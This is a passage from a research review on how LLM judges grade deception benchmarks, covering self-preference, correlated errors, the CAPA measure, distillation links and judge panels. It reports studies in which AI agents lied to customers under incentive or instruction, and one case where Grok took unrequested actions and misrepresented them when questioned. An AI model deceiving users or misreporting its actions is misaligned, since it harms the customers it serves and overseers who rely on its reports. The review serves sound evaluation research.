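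GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, the two judges, agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 percentage points higher when it judged itself than when Sonnet judged it, and it ranked first in both cases. The two judges ranked the nine regraded models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Even on answers where GPT-5.4 had found no clear final choice, Sonnet agreed 94.6% of the time.

These results may show a slight family preference. The second-largest gain under the GPT-5.4 judge was 0.20 points, for GPT-OSS, another OpenAI model. The next largest gain was 0.08, and the other models' scores stayed the same or fell. But these effects are tiny compared with those of other faults in the tests. One benchmark cut off each reply at its first line break, which lowered Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points because the model had not yet reached its answer.

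The main conclusions of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also held with a different judge. Models in the study work as customer-service agents for companies that would rather not give customers what they are owed. The agent first answers a neutral question, which checks that it knows, for instance, that the customer is entitled to a refund. It then has either a business reason to deny the refund or an explicit instruction to lie about it.

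The judge, GPT-5.1, records whether the agent made a false claim and, if so, quotes it word for word. A program counts a lie only if the quotation appears in the agent's part of the conversation. This prevents the judge from calling an agent deceptive on a general impression, though the judge still decides whether the quoted claim is false.

Four other judges regraded stored conversations from three open-weight models. Depending on the judge, the deception rate moved by 3.4 to 6.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 20.3 in a single condition. Every comparison that was checked still held. Models lied more when told to than when they only had a business incentive. When customers started out more trusting, lies succeeded more often and customers caught fewer of them.

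The difference between lying under instruction and lying with only an incentive is robust partly because it is large. Across all 18 models in the study, the average deception rate was about 69% with an instruction to lie and 24–25% with only an incentive. If a new judge shifted scores by a few points, that would not reverse this result, but it could easily reverse the order of two similar models. For example, with distrustful customers and no instruction to lie, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 50%.

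Changing the judge affected some other measures much more than the deception rate. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the deception rate changed by only 4.6 points on average, but the share of lies that customers detected changed by 27.1 points. Two judges can therefore agree closely on how often models lie but differ widely on how often customers detect those lies.

The swap also doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 favours other GPT models, because the researchers did not regrade conversations from GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.1 found no incentive-driven lies from either model, but among unrelated models it also found none from GLM-5.2 and almost none from Claude Opus 4.8.

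### Different thresholds and different concepts

*Confidently Deceptive* used four judges. The two strongest outside judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed on 89.8% of answers, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.80. The study's own judge, GPT-5 Nano, had lower chance-corrected agreement with the others, at 0.60 with Luna, 0.63 with Sonnet and 0.39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two capable judges can therefore agree about deception, but the study's results might still change with another judge.

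These judges had more information than those in the Microsoft audit. They saw the tested model's private reasoning, its answer, and a reference answer. Three of the study's five sets of instructions told the model to give a false answer, so it probably stated that plan outright in some of its reasoning. The rubric also told judges not to flag an answer if the evidence was unclear.

The published agreement rates imply that GPT-5 Nano flagged about 300 of the 600 answers, Sonnet about 280, Luna about 270 and Gemini only about 150. Luna and Sonnet also flagged nearly all of the answers that Gemini flagged. Gemini seems to have used much the same definition of deception but required stronger evidence.

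This differs from the disagreement over GPT-5.5's conversations in *ASSERT*, where the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges flagged almost the same number of conversations, but mostly different ones. If judges differ only in how much evidence they require, a clearer standard can bring their verdicts closer, and each judge will often flag the more deceptive model more. If they object to different behaviour, the ranking depends on which behaviour each model shows more often. Overall rates will not reveal that judges object to different behaviour, so researchers need to compare verdicts on individual conversations.

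The difference in agreement could also come from the conversations themselves, because deception that a model plans in its private reasoning is easier to recognise than a hedge that weakens over six turns. Researchers would need to give the same judges both sets of conversations to find out.

### When a ranking survives a new judge

Scores seem to be most stable when the judge has a narrow question and something to check its answer against. The cybersecurity judge had an answer key, and the customer-service judge had to quote a false claim. The choice of judge mattered most in the Microsoft audit, where the judge had to weigh a whole conversation. The stable results on sensitive personal facts are an exception, perhaps because a model's guess about someone's religion is easier to spot than a misleading impression.

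Large differences in deception scores are more likely than small ones to persist when the judge changes, and comparisons within one model are more reliable than rankings of several. When the same judge grades a model with and without an instruction to lie, any constant bias towards that model affects both scores and largely cancels out. In a ranking, the same bias improves that model's score relative to its competitors'.

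Changing the judge can change rankings even when the benchmark doesn't measure deception. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from three companies regrade 4,000 chatbot contests that people had already voted on. They had predicted that the ranking of the nine chatbots would stay stable, but its correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge.

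A newer version of the same judge can change the scores too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on fixed answers. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to the 4-billion one clearly improved the verdicts, but further increases in size and successive releases of MiniMax's judge did not reliably improve them. A benchmark that upgrades its judge between two test rounds may therefore show a change in honesty when the models' honesty hasn't changed, and the new judge won't necessarily be more accurate.

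Of the deception studies, only the Microsoft audit had several models judge both themselves and one another, which is needed to detect an own-judge advantage. The customer-service study regraded only openly downloadable models and reported how far their scores moved on average. The confidence study reported agreement rates pooled across all the models it tested. In either of these last two studies, a judge could favour models from its own family without changing the published results much.

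## Whether a judge from another developer is independent

The most common remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different company. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built with language models, recommends always doing this. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests whether models favour particular countries in international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge and tested no Anthropic models. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.AI, then regraded the answers as an "independent judge", and the two judges ranked the models consistently.

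A judge from another developer wrote none of the answers it grades, so it can't favour its own. It also lacks most of the familiarity that Awuni and colleagues measured within model families. But it can still make the same mistakes as the tested model, and it may have been trained on that model's outputs.

### When the judge believes the same falsehood

Suppose a tested model, acting as a sales assistant for a brain-training app, tells a customer that people use only 10% of their brains. This is a myth, but whether the model is lying depends on what it believes. The table compares two ways of grading the statement. In the first, the judge labels the statement a lie if the judge itself considers it false. The second, MASK's method, compares the statement with the model's own answer to a neutral question.

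| Tested model believes the myth | Judge believes the myth | Correct label | Label from the judge's own knowledge | Label from MASK's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Yes | No | Honest | Lie | Honest |
| No | Yes | Lie | Honest | Lie |
| No | No | Lie | Lie | Lie |

MASK's method gives the correct label in every row because the judge only has to recognise that "that's a myth" and "it's true" are opposite positions, which requires no belief about brains. A judge that relies on its own knowledge, whichever company built it, misses the lie if it believes the myth and the tested model doesn't.

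When the judge and the model it evaluates both believe the myth, "honest" happens to be the right label. In an accuracy test, the judge would mark a false answer as correct. It could also miss a deception in *ASSERT*, the Microsoft audit, whose definition of deception can include sincere mistakes.

MASK's method does not protect against judges from different companies making the same reading mistake, such as taking a misleading sentence for an evasion. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which greatly reduces a panel's effective number of votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic grader. Possible causes include overly literal reading and a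 reluctance to give top grades, but the data could not separate them.

### How much a different family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is:

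p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the tested model and the judge each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average the researchers measured within families, this rises to 9.8%. With 0.26, their average across families, it is 8.2%. Choosing a judge from another family therefore lowers the figure by only 1.6 percentage points. A judge from the same family with half the error rate would lower it further, to 6.3%.

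The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. Across 15 openly downloadable models, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so using a different family didn't help. The verdicts came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and written verdicts may give different results. The models also assessed fixed claims, not each other's answers.

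Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and its opposite. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this method can't distinguish them from correct answers.

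### Measuring similarity with CAPA

If shared mistakes matter more than which company developed the judge, benchmark builders need a way to measure them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which measures how much more two models agree on multiple-choice questions than expected from their accuracy.

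Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. For each question, we multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. If one model gives option A 0.7 and option B 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agreement on that question is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA also calculates the agreement expected by chance:

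chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The number m is the chance that two wrong answers coincide if each model picks among the wrong options at random, which is 1/3 when there are four options. The final measure is:

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 70 right, and both are right on 60, so both are wrong on 20. On 15 of those 20, they choose the same wrong option. Observed agreement is (60 + 15)/100 = 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52. CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than between independent models, and 1 is the maximum. If the models had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would be about 0.17. A measure that recorded only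 whether each answer was right or wrong would give the same result in both cases.

### Judges and similar models

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They took 8,707 difficult questions and had 39 models answer each one twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in free text. They calculated the CAPA values from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

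The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate, with 51% correct compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Part of the 0.84 correlation reflects real quality, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After allowing for the tested model's accuracy, the partial correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges, including both Gemma models. Similarity was still associated with higher scores from every judge, though less strongly for the largest ones.

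Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but shared errors could produce it without any favouritism. Without an answer key, a judge that gets a question wrong will pass every model that gives the same wrong answer, and models that share its errors also have a high CAPA with it. The researchers say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

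Either way, models that share the judge's errors score too high, and excluding the judge's own family does not fix this. The result applies most directly to benchmarks where the judge must know the facts, and much less to MASK, where the judge compares positions. The judges were open models from 2024, so newer judges may show a weaker effect, as the larger judges in the experiment did.

### The same wrong answers across companies

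*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with a typical other model about 5.5 points more often. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Strong models from competing developers, which many benchmark builders would choose to judge each other,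 are therefore especially likely to share errors.

Errors by more recent models are also only slightly more correlated within families than across them. Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and graded their answers with a program (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). The correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of subjects, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of problems from a mathematics test. A judge from that pool would probably have struggled to grade those problems without an answer key, although some of the failures could be due to mistakes in the key.

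Models might fail together just because some questions are hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accounted for difficulty in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, which tested 18 models from six families. For each pair, they used the other 16 models to estimate how hard each question was, then calculated how often the pair would fail together if difficulty were the only connection. Some pairs failed together significantly more often than that. Judges also endorsed more wrong answers from models with which they shared more of these failures (correlation about 0.51).

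The amount of overlap depends heavily on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model, although one surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Two models can therefore be nearly independent on one kind of task but not another, so builders should measure the overlap on tasks like those in their benchmark.

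### Training on rivals' outputs

Different company names are poor evidence that two models were trained separately. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. If so, a benchmark that used Kimi K3 as an outside judge of Claude models would be using a judge trained partly on a Claude model's outputs.

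The advisory also says that Z.AI, which made GLM-4.7, the second judge in *Poli-Bias*, had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. That can't have affected GLM-4.7, which came out before GPT-5.5, but outsiders can't easily find out what else GLM-4.7 was trained on. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although GPT-5 came out months after R1.

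Published research gives firmer examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

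A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July, before the advisory appeared, and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft. The advisory calls distillation legitimate in general but objects to its scale and to the evasion of access limits. AsiaOne quotes a US official who calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

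Neither dispute matters much for choosing a judge, because preference leakage can arise whether or not the training was lawful. However, Li and colleagues had teacher models judge their student models, and a student that judges its teacher may behave differently.

### Testing for a training link from outside

Distillation also happens outside China. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, write that most leading models may already have learned from each other, and they developed a test to identify a model's teacher. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how well the suspected student predicts each teacher's answers. Because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict, they also measure how well an earlier version of the student predicts the same answers. The most likely teacher is the one whose answers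 became more predictable by the largest margin between the two versions.

In an experiment on 19 student models that the researchers had trained themselves, each with four candidate teachers, the test identified the right teacher every time. Raw predictability did so in at most 29% of cases for any teacher, which is close to guessing. The test requires the token probabilities of the models involved and an earlier version of the student, and it assumes that the student had only one teacher.

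Other tests have different requirements:

- *Watermark Basins* (2026) detected 96% to 100% of students for every teacher it tried, but only where the teacher's text carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern added on purpose.
- *Stemma* (2026) needs only written answers from the suspected model, but it also needs token probabilities from the possible source and assumes that nobody has adapted the suspected model to evade the test.
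- *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) needs only text from both models and made no errors in its trial, but that trial used one teacher and versions of one small student model.

A benchmark builder who wants to know whether a GPT judge learned from Claude usually won't have token probabilities, earlier versions or watermarks. Comparing the models' outputs is easier, but *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that this doesn't always reveal whether two models are related.

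Comparing two models' wrong answers can reveal a risk to the score. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Whatever the explanation, neither model would be a useful check on the other's factual errors. CAPA also works with only the chosen answers, so a builder can run this comparison on closed models.

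### Harsher and weaker judges

A judge from a competing company could also score the tested model too low, and swapping judges alone can't show whether this happens. In the Microsoft audit, GPT-5.5 scored Opus 4.7 far lower than Opus scored itself. The gap could come from GPT-5.5 scoring a competitor's model too low or from Opus scoring itself too high.

The company behind a judge doesn't reliably predict the direction of its bias. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.78 percentage points lower than other judges did. Judges from the same company can also differ in how strictly they score. In *ZenBrain* (2026), which compares memory systems for AI, Claude Opus 4.6 scored every system higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. For the paper's own system, GPT-4o's score was midway between theirs.

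An outside judge may be less able than the model it grades. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because the two often made the same mistakes. They tended to underrate more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. In an honesty benchmark that relies on the judge's knowledge, a weak judge could mistake a true statement for a lie because the statement surprises it. A developer that replaces its own strong model with a weaker one from another company may therefore lose more from the new judge's errors than it gains from its independence.

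### Choosing a rival on purpose

A developer could try to use the risk of hostile judging as a safeguard by having a competitor's model grade its own model. Any bias should then lower the model's score, which would make a good score more convincing.

A judge from a rival developer is not always harsher. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a study of how well models explain the internal workings of other models, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 to grade the same explanations. Gemini gave GPT-5.4's explanations an average of 0.58, while GPT-5.4 gave its own 0.48.

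A developer could choose whichever rival's model grades its answers most leniently. In the Microsoft audit, GPT-5.5 scored higher with the Grok judge than with itself as the judge. To prevent this kind of selection, the developer would have to name the judge before seeing any scores and check how strictly it grades other models' answers. Even a strict judge would still miss errors it shares with the tested model, and if it had been trained on that model's outputs, it might grade similar text leniently.

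The study of explanations used a more cautious rule and kept the lower of the two judges' scores for each example, so neither judge could raise a score by itself. In an honesty benchmark, this rule would count a lie whenever either judge reported one, which would increase false positives. If each judge wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers, independently of the other, a perfectly honest model would appear to lie in almost 10% of cases.

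A judge from a rival developer is most useful for checking a claim about a single model, such as that its dishonesty rate is below a fixed limit. It is less useful for comparisons that include the rival's models. For example, if Meta produced its published MASK scores with the default judges, which come from OpenAI, few people would suspect that these judges inflated the score of Meta's own model. But they might have favoured OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so that model's large lead would need checking with a judge from a third company.

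## Panels of judges from several developers

When every available judge is related to at least one tested model, a benchmark builder can have a panel of judges, usually from different developers, grade the same answers and then combine their verdicts. Panels reduce the effect of any one judge's favouritism, as builders hope, but the judges correct far fewer of each other's mistakes than the panel's size suggests.

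### Why several judges might be better than one

Suppose judges from developers A, B and C each give their own developer's models 6 extra points. If the benchmark averages the three judges' scores, each of those models keeps a bonus of only 2 points, and the bonuses cancel out when the models are ranked against each other. A model from developer D, which has no judge on the panel, ends up 2 points too low relative to the rest. The bonuses also fail to cancel if one judge gives a larger bonus than the others.

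The hope that judges will correct each other rests on a theorem about votes between two possible answers, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters make their mistakes independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. If independent judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine.

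Both conditions matter. If three judges make independent errors but are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time.

### Panels in use

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judges that scored the first version of Google's FACTS Grounding. Each judge marked an answer as accurate only if the supplied document supported every claim that needed support, and the benchmark averaged the three judges' percentages of accurate answers. All nine tested models came from the same three companies, so each had one judge from its own developer and two from others.

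The judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, but this figure doesn't separate favouritism from differences in quality. A rough calculation from the published scores, which is not in the paper, shows that each judge model's lead over the other two was larger when it was the judge than when they were. The difference was 4.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces these differences to a third, or at most about 1.5 points.

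The same calculation gave 22.3 to 27.5 points for the deception audit in *ASSERT*. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the task, because a FACTS judge can check each claim against a document.

The judges in FACTS differed more in severity than in how much they favoured their own developers' models. On the public questions, the GPT-4o judge gave GPT-4o 71.7%, while the Gemini judge gave it 86.7%. These differences did not distort the ranking because every judge scored every model. The models came out in the same order when Jacovi and colleagues combined the judges' separate rankings instead of averaging their scores.

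Google has since used smaller panels. The second version has one Gemini and one GPT judge, so Gemini and GPT models still get half of any bonus that a judge gives to its own family, while Claude and Grok models get none. For a related test of factual recall, Cheng and colleagues compared a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Both produced the same rankings, so the team kept the single judge. That was reasonable for a test with an answer key, but the result is little evidence about whether a single judge is enough for judging deception.

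Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses a panel to judge models' behaviour, including deception of users. Petri is an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the users and simulates the software the tested model uses, and a judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. For the results published in January 2026, two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 scenarios with every tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each scored all 362 transcripts for each tested model.

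Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Both leading models had a judge from their own developer on the panel, and Grok had none. The announcement gives averages across the judges, so outsiders can't calculate how much this helped them. But Anthropic also examined Grok's transcripts and found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned. That finding is harder to attribute to a biased panel.

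The deception game *Four Bridges* uses judges from Google, Meta and Xiaomi to assess models from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, so no judge assesses a model from its own developer. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth costs an agent a point, and only one agent knows which room that is. The judges label each message separately, recording, for example, whether it calls a room safe or proposes a room for another player. They aren't told which agent was informed, which room was the bad one or how the game ended. A program combines each judge's labels with the game record to classify the informed agent's behaviour, and the final classification is the majority of the three.

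All three judges agreed in 346 of 392 games, or 88%. In 45 games two judges outvoted the third, and in one game all three differed, so a person decided. Three people also classified 24 of the games. They matched the panel's category 75%, 83% and 96% of the time, an average of 85%. The average rose to 91% when the comparison distinguished only honest, mixed and deceptive behaviour.

Errors of this size could not explain the main differences between models, since the share of deceptive games ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. They could easily change the order of models with similar shares. The high rate of unanimity is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the same program processes all three judges' labels, and a flaw in its rules would affect all three classifications.

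### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, and their errors were correlated. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

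The effective number of votes shows how much the judges' shared errors reduce the value of the panel. Suppose the errors of k judges all have the same variance v, and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is then v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of n independent judges has a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. At that correlation, the panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges, and a panel of three would carry as much as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68. Adding more judges soon adds little, because a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

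The most correlated judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, GPT-4o and Claude 0.59, and GPT-4o and Gemini 0.52. Using the average of these correlations, the formula gives a panel of all three only 1.40 effective votes. The FACTS and Petri panels used judges from the same three developers, but the models and tasks were different.

Using judges from different families helped little. The correlation between two judges was about 0.44 if they came from the same family and 0.39 if they did not. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, likewise found that judges from the same family agreed about as much as judges from different families.

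To estimate the harm from these shared errors, Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently on items of similar difficulty.

| Dataset | Panel of nine (%) | Best single judge (%) | Simulated independent panel (%) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 7.6 |

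The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of what independent judges would have achieved. The best single judge clearly beat it on two datasets and practically matched it on MNLI. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped, and none of the stable methods of combining votes closed more than 11% of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors on MNLI more alike, reducing the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

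Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Ambiguous items may account for some of the judges' shared errors. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, nine judges that side with the 45 all count as wrong, although their answer is defensible. But ambiguity can't explain most of these shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

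None of these tasks tested honesty. The honesty benchmark closest to them is probably MASK, whose judge also has to work out what a sentence commits the speaker to. Panels that judge deception over a whole conversation could behave differently. In *ASSERT*, the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges flagged mostly different conversations, which suggests that their errors overlap less. But the audit has no correct labels for its conversations, so we can't tell which verdicts are wrong or calculate the correlation between errors.

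### Better than a typical judge, but not the best one

An earlier study was much more favourable to panels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from separate families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own answers and cost less than a seventh as much.

These results don't contradict Kohli's, because the two studies compared panels with different single judges. Verga and colleagues compared their panel with a large model of the kind that builders commonly use, while Kohli compared a panel with whichever of its own members turned out to be the most accurate. A panel can do better than the judge a builder would otherwise have chosen and still do worse than the best one available.

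Kohli's figures show both effects. On MNLI, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, which was better than the judges' average of 67.5% but not meaningfully better than the 71.8% Qwen3-32B scored alone. The panel helped by evening out individual judges' quirks, but where most of the judges shared a mistake, they outvoted any judge that was right.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tests whether models' answers stick to the documents a search system supplies. Combining three judges by majority vote sometimes improved the grading, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high did better alone on one set of questions. The benchmark uses a single judge because it costs less.

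A builder needs correct labels to find out which judge is best. If there are none, a panel is a sensible way to avoid accidentally relying on a poor judge. A builder who has labels may do better by choosing one good judge, as long as it doesn't favour any of the tested models.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose a model lies in 30% of its answers, and every judge misses a third of those lies because they are phrased as vague reassurances. Two unrelated judges report a lie rate of 20%. A third judge, from the model's own family, favours the model and reports 14%. The panel's average is 18%. Averaging reduces the effect of favouritism from 6 points to 2, but it doesn't recover the 10 points that all the judges missed. Adding more unrelated judges who miss the same lies would only move the average towards 20%, which is still below the true rate.

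Pombal and colleagues measured the reduction in favouritism using instructions that a program can check. They combined five judges from different families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as each of its members and reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it. Including good judges contributed more to this improvement than including judges from different families.

A biased judge on a panel of three can change a majority vote only when the other two disagree. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because favouritism probably has its greatest effect on borderline answers, which are also the most likely to divide the other judges. For example, the two unrelated judges might split between "honest" and "deceptive" on an evasive sentence, leaving the decision to the judge from the evaluated model's developer.

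Pombal and colleagues found that judges tend to show more self-preference on criteria they often disagree about, so removing those criteria can reduce the bias. In an honesty benchmark, this would probably also remove many of the subtle evasions the benchmark is supposed to detect. Having people judge the disputed answers would keep those answers in the test.

### Leaving out a model's own judge

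A stricter approach is to ignore any score that a judge gives to models from its own family. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but different sets of judges then grade different families. If one judge is much harsher than the others, models from its own family benefit because that judge's scores don't count for them.

The three-judge table in *ASSERT* shows how much this can matter. When each model's own judge is excluded, GPT-5.5 averages 87.5% (80% from the Opus judge and 95% from the Grok judge), and Opus 4.7 averages 81.5% (64% from the GPT-5.5 judge and 99% from the Grok judge). GPT-5.5 therefore appears 6 points more honest. But the GPT-5.5 judge is the harshest of the three, and GPT-5.5 is the only model whose average leaves that judge out. The Grok judge, the only one unrelated to both models, ranks them in the opposite order, with 95% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Opus.

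This distortion shrinks as the panel grows. If a judge is h points harsher than the panel's average, leaving it out of a panel of k judges raises its own family's raw average by h / (k − 1). The rule could also reward a developer for supplying a harsh judge, because that judge would lower every competitor's score but not the developer's own.

We can correct for this by adjusting for each judge's severity before averaging. A simple version assumes that each score is the tested model's quality minus the judge's severity, and estimates both from the six scores that judges gave to other developers' models. In the best fit, the GPT-5.5 judge is 17.3 points harsher than the panel's average, the Opus judge is 0.7 points more lenient, and the Grok judge is 16.7 points more lenient. We then add 17.3 to every score from the GPT-5.5 judge, subtract 0.7 from the Opus judge's scores and 16.7 from the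 Grok judge's, and average the adjusted scores for each model.

| Tested model | All three judges (%) | Own judge left out (%) | Own judge left out, adjusted for severity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 78.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 66.8 |

The adjustment turns GPT-5.5's 6-point lead into a 3-point deficit. It also raises Grok 4.3's score by 8.3 points, because excluding the lenient Grok judge had left Grok 4.3 with only the two stricter judges. The simple average of all three judges also puts Opus slightly ahead. In that average, the same judges score every model, so differences in their severity don't affect the ranking, but each model's score still includes a third of the bonus from its own judge.

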